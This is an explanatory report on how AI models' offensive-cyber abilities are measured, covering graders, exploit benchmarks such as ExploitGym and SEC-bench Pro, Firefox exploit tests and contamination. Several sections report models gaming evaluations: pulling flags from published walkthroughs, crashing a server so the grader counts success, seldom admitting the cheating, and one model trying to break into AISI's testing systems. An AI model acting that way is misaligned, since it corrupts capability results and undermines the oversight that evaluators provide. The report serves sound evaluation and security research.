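# Measuring the gap between AI-generated exploits and real operational capability

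## What it takes for attack code to count as a capability

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write programs that attack other computers. AI developers, universities and security firms test this ability, usually by setting up a target in a laboratory, giving a model access to it and recording whether the model gets in. The results inform decisions about who may use a model and how fast software makers must repair their products. The results are easy to misread because a model can produce code that looks like an attack but does nothing, or code that works only in the laboratory.

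The US Department of Defense (DoD), in the framework it uses to describe its systems, defines a capability as "the ability to achieve a desired effect under specified standards and conditions". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". By either definition, attack code is not a capability until someone specifies the effect, the conditions and the standard, and shows that the code meets them. For an attacker, operational capability is the ability to reach a chosen goal against a real, defended target, reliably enough to plan around. The last-mile gap is the difference between producing attack code and having that ability.

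### One flaw, from discovery to damage

Suppose a company's customers upload documents to its website. A program on one of the company's servers turns each document into a small preview picture, but it mishandles one rare kind of damaged file. That mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or configuration that could let someone break a security rule. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen official US definitions, and many of them also describe what could happen. The flaw has not harmed the company so far and may never do so.

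A researcher then builds a file that makes the preview program crash, and the company loses a few previews. The file is a proof of concept, meaning an input or program that shows someone can trigger the vulnerability, often only by causing a crash. Usage of the term varies. In *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reserves it for code that would allow exploitation, which is much more than a crash.

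With more work, somebody turns the crash into a file that makes the preview program run the attacker's instructions. This outcome is called code execution, and the file is now an exploit, meaning code that turns a vulnerability into a security effect. The gap between a crash and an exploit is large enough that *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures progress with 16 checkpoints, from reaching the faulty line of code, through the crash, to code execution. Lee and Brumley object to earlier tests that scored a crash as a successful exploit, since crashing a program and controlling it take different skills.

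The attacker now controls one program on one server. The customer records are on another machine, and the preview server has no permission to read them. To steal them, the attacker has to find that machine, gain access to it and copy the data out before anyone at the company notices and cuts off the attacker's access. This chain of steps is the intrusion, and its goal is the stolen records or the ransom they bring.

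An attack chain can fail at any step, or before the first one begins. The AI security company Irregular gives several reasons in its description of *FrontierCyber*, a test built on real systems. The faulty code may not run in the owner's setup, the attacker's input may never reach it, or the flaw may not combine with others into a route to anything valuable. For example, the exploit would not work against the imaginary company if it had switched previews off, even though the flaw would still exist.

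### Known and unknown flaws, protected and stripped targets

A flaw is a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it. NIST's glossary similarly defines a *zero day attack* as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. Once someone discloses the flaw, usually along with a patch, it becomes a known vulnerability, or N-day, where N is the number of days since disclosure.

A test on a zero-day measures discovery as well as exploitation. A test on an N-day can start from public information, and Irregular points out that the model may have seen the advisory or a published solution in training, so a success may reflect recall as well as reasoning. N-day skill is still worth measuring because attackers exploit known flaws. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that it has reliable evidence attackers have used, and US civilian federal agencies must fix them by set deadlines.

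A target's protections matter as much as novelty. A mitigation is a built-in protection that makes a flaw harder to exploit even when nobody has patched it, and modern browsers and operating systems contain several. CISA uses the same word for a temporary workaround that an owner applies while waiting for a patch. A hardened target has its normal or stronger protections switched on. Testers can also strip a target by switching off some of its protections.

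Researchers can have legitimate reasons to switch off a target's protections. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, made each target's protections switchable so that they could separate a model's skill at building exploits from its skill at getting past defences. Lee and Brumley object that switching off protections found on real machines changes the capability being tested. The two groups published in the same month, and both included flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Wang and colleagues ran their main comparison with the protections off, while Lee and Brumley left every default protection on. A "V8 exploit" is therefore a different achievement in each set of results, and readers can't tell which one is meant from a headline that mentions only V8.

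### Five questions that divide the gap

Five questions separate a piece of generated attack code from operational capability.

1. Does the code work?
2. Does it work on a realistic target?
3. How often does it work, and at what cost?
4. Does it lead to a completed intrusion when defenders respond?
5. Can the people of concern use it?

A grader, which can be a program, a person or a model, decides whether an attempt to attack a system succeeded. Many graders use a method from capture the flag (CTF), a security exercise in which participants show success by recovering a hidden string. Recovering the string is good evidence that the attempt exploited some flaw, but it doesn't show which one. Wang and colleagues found that models often recovered the string through a different flaw from the one under test, so they added a second check on how the model obtained it.

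Most CTF results fall short on realism. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developer of the Beam model called its own CTF results a proxy at best. The tasks were isolated, the flags were planted, and the suite had no hardened real-world targets or active defenders. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, likewise states that benchmarks in general show which tasks a model can perform but not how much autonomous attacking will happen in the world.

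Whether an attacker can plan an operation around exploit code depends on how often it works and at what cost, and the acceptable failure rate varies by attacker. A criminal who can try ten thousand websites can use an exploit that fails nine times in ten, but a spy who gets one attempt before the staff notice needs a much more reliable one.

Testers test whole intrusions on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker must complete many linked steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a chain of 32 steps in nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected internal database. Such a range tests whether a model can sustain a long attack. Testers must state separately whether anyone is defending the network.

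A tester who knows the field may get results from a model that a beginner could not. The usual measure of a model's effect is uplift, the improvement in a person's results caused by access to the model. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one that compares people who have the model with people who have some baseline, such as the internet without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the data may not show. The concern is fair, since a study can also find no effect or a harmful one. Exploits are also only one of the things an attacker needs.

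The later questions can still matter when the answer to an earlier one is "no". Wang and colleagues note that a sophisticated attacker could complete a model's unfinished exploit by hand. A "no" to the first question is therefore little reassurance against that attacker, although a beginner couldn't use the same unfinished code.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

"The model can write exploits" can describe both a model that once reproduced a textbook attack on a stripped program while an expert corrected its errors and a model that breaks into a current phone unaided. To avoid this ambiguity, Irregular fixes an environment, an objective and a configuration before each run. A claim about a model needs to specify these three things, along with any human help and the state of the safeguards.

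A capability claim first needs to specify the target software and version, the protections turned on, and the outcome that counts as success. It also needs to specify the attacker's starting access, which can completely change how hard the same target is to attack. In some of Irregular's phone tests, the model starts with an ordinary app already on the device, while in another its only way in is an incoming text message.

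Tests that sound alike give models different information. Wang and colleagues gave models the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but withheld the patch by default. Lee and Brumley supplied the patch but no triggering input.

Human help includes choosing the goal, coaching and correcting mistakes. OpenAI gives the rating Critical to models with extreme cybersecurity capability. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can meet the threshold for that rating by developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems "without human intervention".

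The budget covers time, attempts and computing. On The Last Ones, a run could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, should be reported alongside the budget. Lee and Brumley found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached code execution on one V8 flaw with OpenAI's own scaffold but fell just short with a plain one.

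Test results can reverse depending on whether a model's safeguards are on. "Safeguards off" means that testers have disabled the developer's misuse filters to measure the most the model can do. Even then, a model may refuse, because developers also train refusals into the model itself. With its filters off, GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models in Wang and colleagues' tests. With OpenAI's default filters on and the standard instructions, the filters blocked every attempt. That second result covers only one plain way of asking, and a determined user would try others.

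With all six in place, the vague claim can become this one, which draws on the same tests:

In results from May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted to exploit 898 known vulnerabilities in everyday programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, with standard protections switched off. It could send input to the vulnerable program or, for the kernel, run an unprivileged process on the machine. It had the source code, a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it, but no patch. It worked in the Claude Code scaffold with safeguards off and had one attempt of up to two hours per flaw, without human help after the initial instructions. It achieved code execution through the intended flaw in 157 cases.

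Someone can repeat that test and get a different number, which nobody could do with the original sentence. The claim's scope is also clearer. It answers whether the code works and gives a first figure for how often. The test is only partly realistic, because the flaws come from real software but protections were missing. The claim provides no evidence about defended networks or beginners.

The 157 out of 898 can't be read as a success rate on exploitable flaws because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. The result also has no human score for comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, makes baseline performance one of its six groups of criteria. Others include the test's relevance to a threat and how hard testers tried to get the model's best performance. Cyber results would be easier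 to interpret if they also included baselines.

A claim also needs a date, because disclosures and new techniques keep changing how hard a target is. For this reason, Irregular compares models only when they face the same version of its test at the same time. In late 2025, the company judged in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that publicly available models could solve well-defined tasks but fell short of fully autonomous intrusions. By September 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), that model can discover zero-days in a wide range of hardened targets and turn them into exploits without human steering, given "the right tools and access".

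## Checking that generated attack code works

To check whether generated attack code works, someone has to run it and a grader has to judge the result. The grader can accept code that doesn't do what the test asks for (a false positive) or reject code that does (a false negative). Stricter graders usually produce fewer false positives, but some also reject a lot of valid code.

### Scoring an exploit without running it

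The weakest kind of grader is a model that reads the code and compares it with a reference exploit. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) used this method to grade exploits that 17 models wrote from public descriptions of known vulnerabilities. The test set contained 46 flaws that allow remote code execution, where an attacker runs instructions on the target from another machine, and 22 that expose files an outsider shouldn't see. GPT-5.2 compared each answer with a published exploit and scored it on eight criteria, for a maximum of 26 points.

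OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score on the remote code execution flaws, 16.96. GPT-5.2, which was also the judge, came second with 16.12.

The 26-point rubric measures more than whether an exploit works, so a score of 16.96 does not mean the exploit is about two-thirds functional. The rubric gives up to ten points for targeting the right flaw and for reproducible results. Another seven points are for things an attacker doesn't need: six for avoiding damage and guarding against misuse, and one for documentation. A safe, well-documented program that fails can therefore outscore a working exploit that lacks those qualities. o3 earned 3.56 of the 4 points for safe behaviour but only 2.99 of the 5 for targeting.

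The larger problem is that the code was graded without being run. One wrong value can break an exploit while hardly changing how it reads, so false positives happen easily. False negatives are also possible, because a working exploit may lose points for taking a different approach from the reference.

Chen and colleagues also gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, extra training on exploit examples. Its score on the remote code execution flaws rose from 6.58 to 9.38, while its score on the file-exposure flaws fell from 13.53 to 10.18. These scores measure how closely its answers matched the rubric, so they don't establish how many answers, if any, worked before or after the training. Chen and colleagues recommend that execution remain the main test of correctness, and that model judges supplement it by assessing qualities such as completeness and realism.

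### Crashes and patches

The simplest way to test an exploit by running it is to feed the model's proof of concept to the target and check for a crash. Testers usually build the target with instrumentation that reports memory errors. A crash proves that the input broke something, but the cause may not be the flaw under test. The check also misses some real flaws. Lee and Brumley note that certain bugs in V8's compiler make it produce wrong code without causing a memory error, so they rarely lead to a crash.

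A stricter grader runs the same input on the vulnerable and patched versions of a program, and gives credit if only the vulnerable version crashes. This is good evidence that the patched flaw caused the crash. CyberGym, a widely used benchmark with 1,507 tasks, works this way.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often both rules go wrong. The benchmark contains 344 known vulnerabilities: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and 137 in the Linux kernel. The models received the source code, the files to examine, the type of flaw and the type of error to produce. They had 90 minutes to build an input that triggered the flaw. The team then checked by hand every result that might have been graded wrongly, which gave them a reference answer for each run.

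Six combinations of model and scaffold each attempted all 344 flaws, for 2,064 runs. The totals below are sums of the published results.

| Grader | Runs credited | Wrongly credited | Valid runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash on the vulnerable version | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| Crash before the patch, clean run after it | 289 | 29 | 204 |
| Model weighing evidence from three versions | 455 | 4 | 13 |
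| Manual review (the reference) | 464 | – | – |

Of the 2,064 runs, 581 (28%) crashed the target. In 464 of those (22% of all runs), the flaw under test caused the crash, so one crash in five was unrelated to the task.

The before-and-after rule removed most of those false positives, but it also threw out 44% of the valid runs. The rule requires the patched version to exit cleanly. Even in a valid run, though, the patched program may stop with a harmless error, the test machine may fail, or the patch may leave a related bug that the same input still reaches.

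The choice of rule also changes which model looks better. On V8, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tied at 42 flaws when any crash counted. Opus led 17 to 16 under the before-and-after rule, but GPT-5.4 led 36 to 23 under manual review. On Linux, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 116 of 137 flaws when any crash counted, 52 under the before-and-after rule and 106 under manual review. Reporting only the before-and-after result would make its success rate look like 38% rather than 77%.

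The third grader in the table is also a model, but it does a different job from GPT-5.2 in Chen and colleagues' study. It reads the logs from runs on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions, and decides whether the crash matches the known flaw. The extra version isn't enough without that judgement, since a fixed rule that used all three versions still produced 61 false positives. Someone else needs to replicate the result, because Lee and colleagues built the grader and also did the manual review that scored it.

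False negatives matter most once scores are high. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security tools company depthfirst, the best single model scored 17.9% when CyberGym launched in June 2025, Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. Depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures came from the grader or inconsistent task descriptions, and concludes that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than security skill.

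Even a correctly attributed crash may depend on conditions an attacker wouldn't have. In one evaluation, Lee and colleagues ran every Linux proof of concept with administrator rights. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 73 of the flaws an ordinary user should be able to reach. When the team replayed those 73 proofs of concept without administrator rights, only 24 still worked. For GPT-5.4, the number fell from 46 to 3.

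GPT-5.5 triggered 78 out of 98 flaws in fresh runs that limited it to ordinary user rights from the start. Only 24 of its earlier answers passed when rechecked under that limit, because the original test had accepted an easier route and the answers often relied on it. Measuring what the model can do under a stricter rule therefore requires running it again, not just rechecking its old answers.

All of these results concern proofs of concept. SEC-bench Pro doesn't require models to turn a crash into code execution, so its 464 successes are not a count of exploits.

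### Flags and random challenges

A hidden flag is a secret string that tests for an effect instead of a crash. Recovering it proves a break-in only if there is no other way to get it. The model might instead find the string in a readable file, find the solution online, or recall the answer from training. Even a real attack may have used a different vulnerability from the intended one, as often happened in *ExploitGym*.

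Flags also produce false negatives. A model that takes control of the target but runs out of time before finding the flag scores zero, the same as a model that did nothing. Every model also scores zero on a broken task. *CyberEvolver* (2026) left out eight of the 200 exercises in *NYU CTF Bench*, a set drawn from past student competitions, because they wouldn't start reliably.

A random challenge is the strongest of these graders. It creates a new secret for every run and puts it where only code with the claimed power could read or change it, as in Lee and Brumley's tests. A model can't look up, remember or guess the secret, so success proves that the code had that power over that build of the software. Lee and Brumley require success in all three rounds, which produces some false negatives because an exploit that works only some of the time can fail. The method also takes a lot of engineering,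 and their version works only for V8.

### Passing a test without doing the task

Researchers usually call it cheating when a model passes a test in a way the test's designers didn't intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the word without implying an intent to deceive, and such intent wouldn't change the effect on the score.

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described two types of cheating by models. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer. They found this in Cybench, a set of 40 CTF exercises, where models had searched the web for flags and walkthroughs. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. They found this in CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications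 with known flaws. Some models had overwhelmed the server until it crashed, and the grader counted the crash as a success.

CAISI found that cheating produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and at least 4.8% of runs on its CVE-Bench. It listed four Cybench cases, three from GPT-5 and one from o3.

Later audits found much more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web access and 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. With no rule against cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 runs, and 78 of those passes (37%) involved cheating. Only one model never tried to cheat, and it passed no tasks. The average score was 41.5% with the cheated passes and 26.1% without them.

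CAISI's 0.3% and Kouremetis and colleagues' 37% differ partly because they use different denominators. Dividing by all runs, as CAISI did, lowers the 37% to about 15%. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted more kinds of behaviour as cheating and deliberately left out instructions that other testers often include. The remaining gap is still large, which suggests that the amount of cheating depends heavily on how testers set up the test.

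When Kouremetis and colleagues told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, passes obtained by cheating fell from 78 to 30. Legitimate passes rose from 132 to 174, even though the 174 covers one fewer model. A sterner instruction, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced passes obtained by cheating to 11.

Without a rule, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but only 8 of them honestly. An auditor who subtracted the cheated passes would have put its ability at 8. With the plain instruction, it passed 20, all honestly. A cheated pass doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so an evaluator who scores it as a failure can underestimate a dangerous model.

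Scores can also be inflated without cheating, when the flag is directly exposed. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,056 flags that six models recovered across four CTF benchmarks. An executed attack preceded the flag in 72.9% of cases. In another 10.9%, the model worked out the answer by reasoning, and human reviewers confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. The flag was directly exposed in 151 of these cases, and the model got it from memory or an outside source in only 17.

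Across the four benchmarks, the unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for executed attacks, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%, and the ranking of the models changed. This correction is somewhat harsh because it also removes the answers that reviewers had confirmed as legitimate reasoning.

In two of their cases, network failures kept the model from reaching the target. One model stated that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. Another found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there. Both runs counted as solved. AISI accidentally made one of its tasks impossible. According to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt failed, but it set off a security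 alert.

Benchmarks that stay public for years also leak into training data and search results. Milner and colleagues cite *CTFusion* (2026), in which agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks in *NYU CTF Bench* but 6.3% of the challenges in live competitions. Part of that difference may be because the live challenges were harder. In the same study, web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from published solutions.

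SEC-bench Pro had the same problem. In earlier runs with internet access, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks, and the records showed models fetching the official fix or the original triggering input. In the final runs, which were offline, it solved 106. Lee and colleagues warn against attributing the drop to the loss of internet access alone, because they also changed the grading.

### How audits catch false successes

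An audit starts with the transcript, which records everything the model wrote, every command it ran and every reply it received. The auditor checks where the answer first appeared and whether a real attack came before it. A single command is rarely enough to judge by, because the same command can be honest analysis in one run and a shortcut in another. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector based on the command that produced the flag. It was useless for telling genuine solutions from unsupported ones, raising an alarm on 28.2% of the former and 29.0% of the latter.

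Transcripts are long, so auditors use models to read them. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their model judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious actions, had the judge recheck cases where the two disagreed, and sent any still unresolved to a person. CAISI also recommends automated reading, because checking a few transcripts by hand may miss rare behaviour.

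Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for checking its work. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives attempt rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Not all of these attempts succeeded. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, those results include no successes achieved by cheating.

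Auditors can also fix flaws in the benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) offers a checklist for designing tasks and scoring. Applying it to CVE-Bench reduced the benchmark's overestimate of model performance by 33%.

### Public exploits that didn't work

Security teams outside research laboratories also have to check whether attack code works. In December 2025, researchers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. People soon published programs that they said would exploit it. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reported that, as of December 4, nobody had verified that any of them worked.

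That situation lasted only hours. By 4:30 that afternoon, US Eastern time, Rapid7 had confirmed that a working exploit was public. Black wrote in *Reacting to Shells* that the number of valid exploits, many of them derivative, was approaching 100 around December 8. Trend Micro counted nearly 145 "of various quality". The early failures were therefore a poor guide to the danger. A defender who postponed the update because three of the first programs failed in testing would have been exposed by the evening.

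The episode shows that a count of published exploits is not very informative. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, found 128 of them on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 72 had no stars, which users give to projects that interest them. Most of the useful code came from a few original programs, and much of the rest was copies and noise. The episode isn't a measurement of AI, since people also write exploits that don't work.

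### False bug reports and how maintainers handle them

Volunteers who maintain free software have to check claims from strangers. The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained for much of 2025 about "AI slop", meaning unchecked reports written by models. Some cited functions that didn't exist in the code. By the time the project ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, fewer than one report in twenty was real, according to a summary of Stenberg in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*.

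TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes him on a week in January 2026 when seven reports came in within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but after a good deal of work the team concluded that none was a vulnerability. Maintainers often have to distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities, and a real bug takes longer to dismiss than an invented one. The project stopped paying for reports at the start of February, mainly to remove the incentive to send poor ones.

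Even then, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. In April 2026, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) that the character of the reports had changed once curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, the volume of reports had doubled, nearly all showed signs of AI help, and about 15–16% turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In mid-2026, he was still describing the situation as "high quality chaos" on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

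It isn't clear what caused the improvement. The payments stopped and better models arrived within a few months of each other, and either change could have eliminated the worst reports. The work hasn't become lighter, because at a confirmation rate of 15–16% the team still has to reject about five reports out of six, and these are harder to tell from real ones than reports that cited invented functions.

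Maintainers and bounty programmes use much the same checks as a good benchmark. They reproduce the reported behaviour on a current version, work out whether it breaks a security rule, and check whether someone has already reported it. Some programmes require the sender to supply the proof. Google's v8CTF, for instance, offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a given flaw in the deployed version of V8, and pays nothing for a description alone.

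Three flaws found during Lee and colleagues' work went through this process. One was a new vulnerability in V8, which the team developed as far as code execution, and Google paid $20,000 for it. Google fixed a second V8 flaw but paid no bounty. The third, in SpiderMonkey, was also real but was a duplicate.

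## Choosing targets that resemble real ones

A correctly graded success shows that a model exploited one target. How well that result generalizes to real systems depends on the target, and testers have mostly used four kinds.

| Target | What a success shows | What it leaves out | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF puzzle | The model has a particular attack skill | Large codebases and ordinary configurations | Solutions spread online, and strong models reach the maximum score |
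| Known vulnerability, rebuilt in a laboratory | The model can trigger or exploit a real flaw | Discovery, and often the protections | Advisories, patches and exploits enter training data |
| Known vulnerability with mitigations on | The model can exploit the flaw despite the protections that testers switched on | Discovery, and any protections missing from the test build | The same, and ways around the protections also become public |
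| Current product with no planted flaw | The model can find a flaw and use it | A guarantee that the task has a solution | Every patch or disclosure changes the task |

The targets lower in the table are closer to what an attacker faces, but they are harder to build and to compare over time.

### Puzzles and early benchmarks

The organiser of a CTF guarantees that each puzzle has a solution, whereas an attacker can spend days on real software that turns out to be sound. Puzzles are cheap to run, though, and AI developers have widely adopted Cybench, whose exercises come from four CTF competitions.

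Cybench no longer separates the best models. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic wrote that the model solved all 35 exercises it was given in each of ten tries, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about frontier models. The older Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 100%, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of that card. The two models performed very differently on harder targets.

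A test of security knowledge is not much like a real attack. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models scored about 70% on questions about security. The same generation of models succeeded 20–40% of the time in contests where they had to attack and defend at once, and 22% of the time against robots.

*CVE-Bench* (2025) moved to real web applications with known critical flaws, and the best agent exploited up to 13% of those flaws. That result is outdated because it predates all the models discussed below.

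Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, which requires only an input that triggers each flaw. Anthropic has since stopped reporting the benchmark in its system cards because scores are too close to the maximum.

Even the date when models mastered CyberGym is uncertain. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in late 2025. The chart values in *Section 3* show the same model solving 51% with one try per task. Both could be true if the first statement allowed for repeated tries, but Ben Asher and colleagues gave no score.

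Near-perfect scores also made it harder to compare different developers' models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that scores were close to the maximum on the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Newer benchmarks, including ExploitGym, showed the difference.

### ExploitGym

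ExploitGym uses 898 flaws, of which 520 are in everyday programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. An agent receives the source code, details of the flaw, the compiled program and its launch settings. It then attacks a separate running copy, which it can reset any number of times.

For a run to succeed, the agent must capture a flag that requires unauthorised code execution. A judge model must then confirm from the run's record that the exploit used the supplied flaw.

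Wang and colleagues checked two judges against human reviewers on 58 runs. The verdicts of a judge built on GPT-5.5 matched the human verdicts on every run. Those of a judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 differed on two, both times because it credited an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. Only a Claude-based judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so their totals may be slightly too high.

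The table gives the results from May 2026, with safeguards off and two hours per flaw. The last column adds up the published results for the three kinds of software.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes, mitigations off | Successes repeated with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
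| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags through a flaw other than the supplied one, and Mythos Preview captured 69 that way. Wang and colleagues read the records and found that the agent had usually found a more useful flaw near the intended one. In a few cases, the agent rejected the supplied flaw as unusable and searched for a new one elsewhere in the program.

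A software maker deciding how urgently to fix one flaw needs the success counts. Someone worried about break-ins should also look at the flag counts, because an attacker can use any flaw that gives access. The two leading models have nearly the same number of flags, but those counts may overstate the models' ability, since old versions of software contain other flaws that the models may have learned about in training.

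Turning on the mitigations removed 71% of Mythos Preview's successes, 82% of GPT-5.5's and all but three of GPT-5.4's. The effect varied by software. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes on V8, but only 25 of 107 on everyday programs and 3 of 12 on the kernel. GPT-5.5 kept 3 of 27 on V8 and 8 of 22 on the kernel. A single ranking of the two models would not show that GPT-5.5 led on the kernel with or without mitigations.

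These percentages measure the effect of mitigations imprecisely, because Wang and colleagues reran only the tasks that a model had already solved. Some of those exploits might have failed on a second try even with nothing changed, which would exaggerate the effect of the mitigations. The totals with mitigations on may also be too low, because a model might have solved some of the tasks it first failed if it had tried them again. The 45 successes are best read as proof that Mythos Preview can sometimes get past standard protections.

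Even with mitigations on, the V8 target is only a stand-alone version of Chrome's JavaScript engine, without the outer sandbox that Chrome uses to confine a compromised web page. An attacker who succeeded against it would still need to escape that sandbox to take over an ordinary user's computer.

The choice of flaws also affects the score. Some of the kernel flaws come from a Google programme in which people had already submitted working exploits, while others come from an automated tool that reports errors whether or not anyone can exploit them. On V8, models did better on flaws reported by people than on those found by automated testing. Across all runs, including some with a longer time limit, models exploited 239 different flaws, so at least that many are exploitable with mitigations off, but nobody knows the true number.

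A model may also fail for reasons that have little to do with skill. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Opus 4.7 scored below the older Opus 4.6, and the records showed it often gave up early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit. When Wang and colleagues gave models six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still achieving new successes well after two hours.

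In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published later in 2026, Anthropic used a revised version of ExploitGym with 869 flaws and reported an improvement over Mythos 5. Each model judged its own runs, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from May. The time limit still matters for newer models. Zvi observes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with two hours per flaw but fell behind with six.

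### The Firefox tests

Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser show how quickly results can change on one target, and how much they depend on the flaws available. The work began with a two-week search for new flaws in early 2026, in which Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the current version of Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity.

Ben Asher and colleagues then asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target machine. They ran the test several hundred times, for about $4,000, and the model succeeded twice. Both exploits worked only because the testers had removed some of the browser's protections, most importantly the sandbox. The team concluded in March that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and predicted that this gap wouldn't last long.

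Anthropic turned the exercise into a fixed test on Firefox 147, using flaws that Mozilla had patched in version 148. The model received 50 groups of crashes and had five tries starting from each, for a total of 250. As before, the target was the JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 72.4% of tries, according to *Section 3*.

Nearly all of those successes used the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes the model started from. When Anthropic removed the two bugs and ran the test again, the rate of full code execution fell to 4.4%. The share of tries with at least partial control barely changed, from 84.0% to 85.2%. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview achieved code execution with four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 did so with one, and only unreliably.

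The 72.4% is relevant to an attacker who has a large collection of crashes and can choose among them, because one good bug is enough, while the 4.4% is more relevant to a defender who wants to know how dangerous a typical Firefox crash is. Neither number is a success rate against the browser that people use, because both tests ran without the sandbox.

Newer models have nearly reached the maximum score on the original version of the test. Anthropic reports full exploits in 131 of 250 tries for Opus 5 (52.4%), 221 for Mythos 5 (88.4%) and 245 for Mythos 5.1 (98.0%), all with safeguards off. It did not publish these results with the two easy bugs removed, so the rise to 98% may show that models exploit a few good bugs more reliably, more than that they can exploit many different ones.

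### Contamination

Cutting off a model's internet access stops it from looking up the answer during a test, but doesn't prevent contamination from answers, or parts of them, that were in its training data.

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites an analysis of programming benchmarks in which models passed leaked tasks up to 4.9 times as often as tasks that hadn't leaked. It also describes a more basic problem with Juliet, a suite of more than 80,000 test cases for tools that look for flaws. Juliet's file names include the type of flaw, so a model can give the right answer without analysing the code.

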